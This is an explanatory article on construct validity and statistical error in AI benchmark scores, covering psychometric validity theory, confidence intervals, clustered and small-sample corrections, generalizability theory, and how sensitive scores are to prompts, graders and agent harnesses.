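# Construct validity and measurement error in AI benchmark scores

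## What a benchmark score is taken to show, and where error enters

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to an AI model to find out what it can do. A scoring rule turns each response into a number, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the benchmark score is the average over the items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, as intended to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model gives a short answer to each problem, which counts as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer.

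Nobody directly observes the ability that a benchmark score is taken to show, which is usually called a capability. If a model answers 400 of 500 mathematics problems correctly, its score of 80% describes its performance on those problems on that occasion. To call the model "good at mathematics" is to claim that it has an ability that should also show up on problems nobody has written yet. People mostly want to know about that ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) observes that users and policymakers have little interest in any particular mathematics benchmark. They care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

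Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like an intelligence test, and ask what each inference from its scores requires. Inferring how the model would do on new problems of the same kind requires fairly little: the items must be independent of the model (absent from its training data, for instance), drawn independently from one population, and sufficiently numerous. These conditions can be relaxed somewhat, but the estimate becomes less precise. Inferring mathematical ability in general requires further assumptions about how the items relate to mathematics, which sampling theory cannot provide.

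### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier with tests of anxiety and intelligence. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Its main innovation was the term construct validity. The classic statement of the idea is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". An AI capability fits this definition if "people" is widened to include models. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct.

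Two older kinds of validity are easier to check. Criterion validity is the correlation between test scores and an outside result the tester cares about, such as later job performance. Content validity requires the test items to be a proper sample from a defined universe of items. Cronbach and Meehl thought construct validation was necessary when no criterion or universe of items is fully adequate to define the quality being measured, which seems true of "mathematical reasoning" in a language model.

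In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation. It could also be evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, but the test may instead measure academic ambition, with ambitious students sweating more over a failure. A correlation of 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale would support the anxiety interpretation, and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims would make ambition a less likely explanation.

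*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) named two patterns of correlation between tests. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same construct correlate strongly, and discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs correlate less. In Kearns's illustration, a model that does better than average on MATH, a set of competition problems, should also do better than average on the much harder FrontierMath, and its MATH score should be a better predictor of its FrontierMath score than of its score on a history quiz.

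A test can fail on discriminant validity alone. Campbell and Fiske recounted the case of a social intelligence test from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with matching parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.31 to 0.48. These figures gave little reason to think that social intelligence was distinct from general mental alertness.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that few AI benchmarks, if any, have gone through construct validation, so a new benchmark can only be compared with others that may be invalid. Cronbach and Meehl used the history of the thermometer to give a partial answer to this kind of problem. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Later they trusted it over that sense, because its readings were more regular and a theory of heat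 explained them. A flawed measure can therefore be a starting point, although AI evaluation does not yet seem to have a theory as solid as the theory of heat.

### Two ways to fall short

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) divides threats to construct validity into two kinds. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out part of what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because students take it without calculators, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark made of AIME problems does not test arithmetic with large numbers.

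The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something besides the construct. It can lower a score, as when a science exam uses language that weak readers cannot follow. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a strict output format. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required specific formats that can be hard for models regardless of the task. Construct-irrelevant variance can also raise a score, when the format reveals the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested this on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten answer options each. A model that saw only the options, with neither the question nor the image, chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

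Messick also insisted that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same score of 80% could be good evidence that a model can solve school problems but poor evidence that it can do research mathematics.

### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. It is easy to confuse with validity because both involve agreement between measurements. Campbell and Fiske placed them on one continuum, with reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity as agreement between very different ways.

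A model can score well on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public portion of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On held-out test questions, the model outscored every frontier model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It did this by learning regularities in how the questions and answers were written.

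Those regularities also held for questions outside the model's training set, so a second sample of similar questions would presumably give a similar score. The score is reliable in that sense, but it doesn't measure skill in reading X-rays, at least for this model.

The conclusion is weaker for ordinary models. The same team ran four frontier models on six image and video benchmarks without the visual input, and on average the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. That ratio is not corrected for random guessing, and a model that can answer without the visual input may still use it when it is available. The result does show that a model can score high on these benchmarks with very little use of the visual input.

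### Five parts of a score

It helps to write the possible errors down as terms in a sum. For a model m on a benchmark b:

S(m,b) = C(m) + D(b) + B(m,b) + I(m,b) + R(m,b)

A benchmark score is the sum of the model's capability, the benchmark's overall difficulty, a benchmark-specific deviation, item-sampling error, and run-to-run error. Suppose a model scores 80% on a 500-item mathematics benchmark, and we know the true value of every term.

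| Term | What it is for the invented model | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, C | Its average score over many well-made mathematics benchmarks of ordinary difficulty | 74.0 |
| Overall difficulty, D | These problems are easier than usual, for every model | +5.0 |
| Benchmark-specific deviation, B | Its training included many problems in this style, so it does better here than its general ability would suggest | +3.0 |
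| Item-sampling error, I | These 500 items suit it a little less than other items of the same kind would, at a cost of 8 correct answers | −1.6 |
| Run-to-run error, R | It got 2 fewer items right on this run than it does on average | −0.4 |
| Benchmark score, S | 400 of 500 correct | 80.0 |

A reader of the published result sees only the bottom row. The values in the other rows are invented, and estimating each real value takes a different kind of evidence.

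Run-to-run error is the easiest to estimate, because an evaluator can run the test again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluation statistics, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Item-sampling error arises because a benchmark contains only some of the possible items of its kind. An evaluator can estimate it from the spread of results across items, but not by rerunning the same 500 problems.

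Separating a benchmark's difficulty from models' capability requires scores from many models on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both from such data, using an S-shaped curve to relate them to scores. This is more realistic than a plain sum because scores cannot go below 0 or above 100. The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where few models do well. For many purposes, difficulty is harmless because it shifts every model's score alike and cancels out when comparing two models on the same test.

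The benchmark-specific deviation remains when two models are compared, and it can reverse their order. A rival with a capability of 76 and no such deviation would have an expected score of 76 + 5 = 81, while the invented model's is 74 + 5 + 3 = 82. The invented model would score higher on average despite being weaker at mathematics, and adding more items of the same kind would not change that. One benchmark alone cannot distinguish a capability of 74 with a deviation of 3 from a capability of 77 with no deviation.

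Both of Messick's threats can contribute to this term, and so can choices in the test procedure. A feature of the procedure that could have been different, such as the prompt wording or the grader, is called a facet. If an evaluator always uses the same prompt and it happens to suit one model, the benefit becomes part of that model's deviation, and the evaluator cannot detect it by repeating the run.

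### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it for benchmarks by supposing that the items are random draws from a much larger, unseen population of items. For independent items marked right or wrong, with a share p correct out of n,

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For the invented model the standard error is about 1.8 points, which gives an interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

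Miller splits the variance (the square of that standard error) into one part from the choice of problems and another from the randomness of the model's answers. At one extreme, the invented model solves the same 400 problems on every run, and all the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems. At the other, it has a four-in-five chance of solving each problem, and all the uncertainty comes from the randomness of its answers. A single run cannot distinguish these cases, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points for both.

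Coverage is how often intervals computed by a given method contain the quantity they estimate. If researchers drew a thousand 500-item benchmarks from the same population of problems and computed a 95% interval from each, about 950 of the intervals should contain the model's accuracy on the whole population. Actual coverage can be well below 95%. *Position*, a 2025 paper on small benchmarks, argues that the standard method usually understates uncertainty dramatically when there are fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case where a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, as though the model's accuracy on the whole population were known exactly.

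Coverage also depends on which quantity the interval is supposed to contain, and for benchmarks this matters more than the arithmetic used to compute the interval. The invented model's accuracy on the population of similar problems is 82%, which lies within the interval from 76.5% to 83.5%. Its expected score on an equally easy benchmark that gave it no special advantage would be 79%, which the interval also contains, though largely by luck. With 50,000 items instead of 500, the interval would be about a tenth as wide and centered near 82%, so it would almost certainly miss 79%.

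Even when evaluators don't use a benchmark score to infer capability, they must choose what it estimates. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a guide to the statistics of AI evaluation. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is expected performance on the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is expected performance on the wider population of similar items. An interval for benchmark accuracy can be narrower because it can leave out item-sampling error. As a result, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

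Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks the narrower target, performance on the particular questions, is rarely the right one. The exceptions are cases where those questions matter in themselves, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of famous open problems. Otherwise people care about the ability behind the answers. This could mean accuracy on similar problems or mathematical ability in general, and the benchmark-specific deviation is the difference between the two.

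The formulas don't settle which of these terms a reported interval should cover, and there are four views on the question. The first is that the interval should cover the choice of questions as well as run-to-run error. The second adds prompts, graders and settings. The third treats capability as a hidden quantity that analysts must estimate from many benchmarks at once, so the calculation includes the benchmark-specific deviation. The fourth is that no interval helps until someone has defined the capability.

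## The view that the interval should cover the choice of questions

Most published benchmark scores come with no interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers include any statistics. In 2024, when Miller set out the methods that most evaluators who report intervals now use, papers usually just printed the highest score in bold. The requirement under this view is fairly modest. A benchmark is a sample of questions, another sample would have produced a different score, and readers should know roughly how different.

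### The standard error of one score

Miller's split of the variance comes from writing a model's score on question i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the average score the model would get if it answered that question over and over, and ε_i is the luck of a single attempt. The average over n independent questions then has variance

( Var(x) + E[σ_i²] ) / n

Var(x) is large when some questions are much easier for the model than others. E[σ_i²] is the variance due to chance in the model's answer to each question, averaged over questions. With right-or-wrong scoring, the two add up to p(1 − p), so an evaluator can compute the standard error from just the score and the number of questions. The invented model answered 400 of 500 questions correctly, so its standard error is 1.8 points and its 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points.

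An evaluator can shrink the luck term by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The reduction can be much smaller on real benchmarks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model, and narrowing it further would require more problems.

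Miller advises against the seemingly easier fix of lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature zero, a model that had a 60% chance of answering a true/false question correctly gets it right every time, and one that had a 40% chance gets it wrong every time. This removes the randomness in individual answers but increases the variance between questions, which triples in Miller's example from 1/12 to 1/4.

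### Questions that come in groups

The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent. Reading-comprehension benchmarks break this assumption because they ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

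For every pair of questions i and j in the same group c, the extra term multiplies the two scores' distances from the average score s̄, then adds up the products. It is positive when the model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together. If it always does, each group counts as a single observation.

The correction can be large. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On results from Anthropic's models, its clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, clustering increased the standard error by only about 10%.

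Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such intervals on actual model answers. GSM-Symbolic is a set of templates for grade-school word problems, and each template can generate many variants. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer several thousand variants, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 and calculated the score on each set. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each set used 100 different templates and 9.2 points when it used 10 templates with 10 variants of each. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with 10.

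Resampling whole templates, which follows the same logic as Miller's correction, raised coverage only to 85%, since ten templates give little information about how much templates differ. Qiu got better coverage with a formula from survey statistics, in which taking m items from each source multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 using templates from outside the test set, based on other questions. Widening the interval by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8 times, gave coverage of 93%. This estimate of ρ is specific to the model and benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ was only about 0.04.

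### Comparing two models

Most readers want to know which of two models is better, and here the choice of questions matters less than the separate intervals suggest. Suppose a second model gets 420 of the same 500 problems right, for a score of 84%, and the answers line up like this:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 373 | 27 |
| First model wrong | 47 | 53 |

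Both models took the same test, so their results can be compared problem by problem. The 426 problems on which they agree are no evidence that either is better. Scoring each problem +1 where only the second model succeeds, −1 where only the first does and 0 otherwise gives a variance of 74/500 − 0.04² = 0.146. The standard error of the average is then √(0.146/500), or 1.7 points, and the interval for the second model's lead runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points. On this calculation the lead is statistically significant. If the models had taken different tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.79² + 1.64²) = 2.4 points and the interval would run from −0.8 to 8.8 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

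The gain depends on how much the same questions are hard for the different models. The correlation between their scores in the table is about 0.5. Miller works at Anthropic, whose summary of his paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), gives a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks.

Miller's invented example shows how much this can change the reading of a results table. A model called Dreadnought beats another, Galleon, on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses on the third by 2.5. When the analysis uses paired differences, and clustered standard errors where needed, only Galleon's win is significant. That benchmark had 5,000 questions, while one of Dreadnought's wins came on a benchmark with 164 questions.

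Repeated answers are also more useful in a paired comparison. Pairing removes much of the variation in question difficulty, so luck in the individual answers makes up more of what remains. Wang calculated the effect for HumanEval, the 164-question programming benchmark in Miller's example. For two models near 50%, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Also averaging over many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

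The same quantities show in advance whether a benchmark is big enough. The number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect, ω² is the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' average scores, σ² is each model's luck term and K is its number of answers per question. The constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, leaving out luck in the answers. Including luck, with one answer per question and Miller's other example values, quadruples the requirement to nearly 3,900 questions. A 500-problem benchmark with the 1.7-point standard error above would reach 80% power only if the true gap were about 4.8 points or more.

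Changes in the rate of rare events are even harder to detect. Safety benchmarks often count harmful responses, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the power of eight such test suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. A developer could halve the rate of harmful answers and quite likely see no statistically significant improvement on these tests, although some of them are still large enough to put a useful upper limit on one model's rate.

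### Small benchmarks

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. Many newer benchmarks have few questions, because expert-written questions are expensive. With 19 correct answers out of 20, the usual formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to measure how often the usual 95% interval contains the true accuracy. They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall that gets much worse with fewer questions.

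The trouble comes from using the observed score in place of the true accuracy when computing the standard error. Near 0% or 100%, this makes the standard error too small. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the substitution. It contains every accuracy p that satisfies

| score − p | ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

so each candidate value is judged by its own standard error. For 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 76% to 99%. For a perfect 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely gives almost the same answer, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. Wilson's interval has weak spots too. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) puts its worst coverage at 89%, for 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%, but it is usually within 2.5 percentage points of the target.

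Intervals are harder to correct when questions come in groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, intervals based on clustered standard errors also covered the true value less often than stated on small benchmarks, and only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups reached the stated coverage. The test somewhat favored that method, since its assumptions matched the process that generated the data. Many evaluators instead use the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on random resamples of the results, but it also produced intervals that were too narrow. Arawjo's simulations led to the same warning about the bootstrap for benchmarks with fewer than 100 items.

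None of this makes much difference to the 500-problem example. The Wilson interval for 400 correct answers is 76.3% to 83.3%, a shift of about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The choice of which accuracy to estimate makes a bigger difference. In the NIST guide *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) base their statistics on the distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all potential questions like them. They evaluated 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

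Their main finding about the simple interval is that it is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it was much wider than an interval designed for benchmark accuracy. When the target is generalized accuracy, more runs per question would narrow it. Readers therefore need to know which accuracy "80% plus or minus 3.5 points" refers to before they can judge whether the width is right.

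The simple interval always includes item-sampling error, which is irrelevant to accuracy on the benchmark itself. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) gives an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. One run establishes its benchmark accuracy of 50%, but on a 500-problem benchmark the simple formula still gives a margin of error of 4.4 points. That margin is correct for the model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind.

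In Zhou and colleagues' data, chance differences between runs accounted for about a quarter of the variance of a single answer from the median model. If the invented 80% model were similar, its interval would be plus or minus 1.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.5 for generalized accuracy.

They also show that treating the 495 answers from five runs on 99 problems as if they came from 495 independent questions gives the wrong interval for both targets. For the typical model, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% with an interval 8.6 points wide, but the correct widths were 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for the benchmark itself. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors on the leaderboard were too close to rank with confidence.

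Keller and colleagues' preferred tool is the generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that is common in other sciences but that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version,

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a_m − d_i

where p is the probability that model m answers question i correctly, a_m is the model's ability and d_i is the question's difficulty. The analyst assumes that the difficulties come from a bell curve and estimates its spread from the data. Generalized accuracy is then the average of p over the whole curve, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark happens to have. In the NIST tests this gave similar estimates to simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, and the results hold only when the model fits the data reasonably well, which analysts can partly check.

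The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The models answered each table problem more consistently from run to run than each logic question, but their performance varied more between table problems. An evaluator who wanted a tighter estimate would therefore gain more from writing new questions for the table task and from rerunning existing ones for the logic task.

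Researchers disagree about whether the interval should describe performance on the fixed set of questions or on the larger set they represent. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator, while noting that people often treat benchmark questions as representative of a larger set. Ye gives the fixed set a larger role than Wang does, and would use it for comparing two models on the same problems. In the 500-problem comparison, if each model repeated its own answers on every run, the second would be better on this benchmark by 4 points, with no uncertainty. Its lead on new problems of the same kind could still be anywhere from 0.6 to 7.4 points. The wider interval seems the better default, since few people choose a model for its ability to answer 500 published questions.

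### The case for this view and its limit

The strength of this approach is that researchers can test whether its intervals cover their target. Qiu could take a large pool of problems with a known average score, draw small benchmarks from it thousands of times, and count how often the intervals contained that average. Nobody can do the same for "mathematical ability", because it has no agreed true value. The approach also requires no theory of what mathematics is. It assumes only that there are enough questions, and that they are independent draws or the evaluator knows how they are grouped. Any claim that extends beyond the benchmark's own questions has to allow for at least the error that comes from the choice of questions.

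The weak point of this view is its assumption that the questions are a random sample from a larger population. Miller calls that population hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and benchmark builders rarely draw their questions at random. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own study idealizes in this way, since it treats the most recent LeetCode problems available as a random sample of programming problems.

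Even with perfect random sampling, the interval would only cover questions like the ones in the benchmark. Anthropic describes the target as the average across "all possible questions" and as a measure of the underlying skill, but the formula can't support a claim that broad. If a benchmark consists of AIME problems, the problems in its imagined population also have convenient numbers, so the interval doesn't cover arithmetic with awkward ones. If every question is multiple choice, so is every question in the population. The calculation also holds the prompt and the grader fixed.

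In Qiu's work on grouped questions, resampling repositories produced intervals with 0% coverage when all 40 tasks in a test came from a single code repository, because one repository contains no information about how repositories differ. A whole benchmark written by one team, in one format, from one kind of source has much the same problem. Its questions can show how much similar questions vary, but estimating how much a differently built benchmark would change the score requires results from other benchmarks.

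## The view that it should also cover prompts, graders and settings

Two evaluators can give the same model the same 500 problems and report different scores because one asks for only the answer and the other asks for step-by-step working. If the answers are essays, each evaluator also needs a grader, now often another language model (an "LLM judge"), and they may choose different ones. When both sets of choices are reasonable, neither score is more correct than the other. On this view, an evaluator samples a prompt and a grader much as a benchmark builder samples questions, and the interval should account for both kinds of sampling.

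### Generalizability theory

The statistical tools come from educational testing, where a pupil's mark can depend on who marks the essay and which topic came up. Lee Cronbach, co-author of the 1955 paper on construct validity, developed generalizability theory with colleagues in the 1960s. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, date the first article to 1963 and say the theory deals with the "multifaceted errors" of a measurement. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, say most researchers associate its beginning with a 1972 monograph.

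An analyst first names the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should tell apart, such as pupils or AI models. The analyst then lists the facets and decides which versions of each are acceptable. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, warns that this takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistics. A prompt that adds a grading criterion is a different test rather than a rewording of the same one.

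The analyst then runs a small crossed pilot, in which every grader scores every answer under every prompt. This separates two kinds of disagreement between graders. One grader may be stricter than another on every answer, which shifts all the scores together. Or the two may disagree about which answers are better, which changes the order of the scores and is called an interaction between graders and answers. The pilot yields a variance for each facet and each interaction, which the analyst can use to project the error of untried designs, such as ones with more prompts or fewer graders. Practitioners call the pilot a G-study and the projection a D-study.

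Kishore's worked example uses artificial data. Three language models grade 120 short requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each, for 7,200 scores in all. An evaluator who only reran one combination of grader and wording would find excellent agreement between runs, typically about 0.93. The generalizability coefficient, a form of reliability, is

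σ²(requests) / ( σ²(requests) + σ²(error) )

and its error term also includes disagreement between wordings and between graders about which requests are better. For a single combination it is only 0.74.

| Design | Gradings per request | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 grader, 1 run | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 wording, 1 grader, 5 runs | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 wordings, 1 grader, 1 run | 4 | 0.84 |
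| 2 wordings, 2 graders, 1 run | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 wordings, 3 graders, 1 run | 12 | 0.93 |

Rerunning one combination is the least useful way to use the budget. These figures apply to how the requests are ranked. If score levels matter too, differences in strictness also count as error, and the 0.74 falls to 0.67.

An evaluator interested only in these three graders' judgments can treat them as fixed, which raises the coefficient in the last row from 0.93 to 0.98. The coefficient rises because the claim no longer extends to other graders, much as an interval for benchmark accuracy can be narrower than one for generalized accuracy. A harder problem is that a pilot with few graders provides little evidence about graders in general. Kishore estimates the variance in strictness between the three at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

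### Why more items do not remove the error

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this theory to AI evaluation under the name "total evaluation error". The method uses a mixed model, as the NIST guide does. It treats each result as a sum:

Y = average + item + prompt + temperature + grader + interactions between pairs of these + leftover error + run-to-run noise

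Leaving temperature aside, the variance of an average over N items, V prompts, M graders and R runs is

σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_grader/M + σ²_item×prompt/(NV) + σ²_item×grader/(NM) + σ²_prompt×grader/(VM) + σ²_leftover/(NVM) + σ²_run/(NVMR)

σ²_prompt, σ²_grader and σ²_prompt×grader are not divided by the number of items, so with one prompt and one grader they stay at full size however long the benchmark is. The ordinary standard error omits these terms and shrinks as items are added, so the interval narrows around the score that this prompt and grader would give.

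Suppose the invented 80% model's accuracy varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 1 or 2 points, and the evaluator picks one prompt at random. If the prompt effects follow a bell curve, the ordinary 95% interval contains the model's average accuracy over all such prompts this often:

| Problems | Ordinary margin of error | Coverage if prompts vary by 1 point | Coverage if prompts vary by 2 points |
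|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±3.5 | 91% | 81% |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 | 67% | 41% |
| 50,000 | ±0.35 | 27% | 14% |

Part of the remedy needs no extra calls. The evaluator can split the 500 problems into five groups of 100 and use a different prompt wording for each group, which divides the prompt variance by five. If prompts vary by 2 points, the correct margin of error falls from 5.3 points to 3.9.

Messing found the same decline in coverage with real grading data. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Messing had three language models grade 4,676 of these matches under five prompt wordings. Intervals based on one grader and one wording had reasonable coverage with samples of 100 matches, but at 2,000 matches they contained the average over all 15 combinations of grader and wording only 78% of the time. Intervals from the full model stayed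 at or above 95%, though they were somewhat wider than needed to cover that average because they also account for graders outside the panel.

### The main source of error differs between benchmarks

Messing's safety example uses AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which funded the work. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, answered 36 demonstration prompts, and three language models graded whether each answer was safe. Most answers were plainly safe, and the graders disagreed mainly about the 6% or so that were borderline.

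Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Their interaction with items added 16.7% and their interaction with prompts 12.4%, so 73% of the variance involved the choice of grader. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Three graders are few for such an estimate, but the graders' total share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one of them.

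On this benchmark and in a second exercise on political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so correct intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide. For AILuminate, Messing projected that using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using the full set of combinations would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

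The results were very different for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects that is scored with only an answer key. Variation between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. For a benchmark like this, the item-sampling interval of the first view is nearly sufficient, at least until the evaluator has used all the questions.

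That 2.7% depends on a decision about which prompts are acceptable. Messing had tried a fifth prompt that did not tell the model to answer with a letter. Many responses ran on until they were cut off, and Messing excluded the prompt because it changed the answer format. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion seems right, but the width of the interval can depend more on the list of acceptable prompts than on any of the calculations.

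For AI agents, the equivalent of a prompt is the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks whose leaderboard shows intervals based only on reruns of the same tasks. Messing reanalyzed results for 17 models under six harnesses and found that how well a model suited a harness varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, but all 16 pairs overlapped once the intervals accounted for the choice of tasks and harness. The error from the choice of harness matters to a reader who wants to know which model is the better agent, though a company that will only ever use one harness can ignore it.

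### How much does wording change a score?

Estimates of prompt sensitivity range from under one point to more than seventy, mostly because researchers measure different things. The largest comes from *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), an IBM study that used a language model to reword problems from three benchmarks. An average of 20 rewordings per problem passed a check that the correct answer had not changed. Across eight open-weight models (those with downloadable weights), the gap between the worst and best case averaged 74.7 points. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best.

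The worst-case score, however, counts a problem as wrong if the model fails any one of its versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 21 versions of a problem only 34% of the time, while still scoring about 95% under any one wording. The IBM result is therefore good evidence that small models' answers to individual problems are fragile, but much weaker evidence of how far an average score would move.

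Meta's *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question and includes stronger models. It altered the text of multiple-choice questions and recorded the largest drop in accuracy that each type of change produced, averaged over six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to typos, spacing errors and similar damage, but 0.4 points to paraphrasing. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. Typos are not quite a facet in the sense used here, since they make a question harder to read and evaluators rarely include them on purpose. Quotation marks and line breaks around a prompt are closer to an arbitrary choice, and they were among the changes that most affected the ranking of the six open-weight models. Across all types, a single change altered that ranking in 63% of cases.

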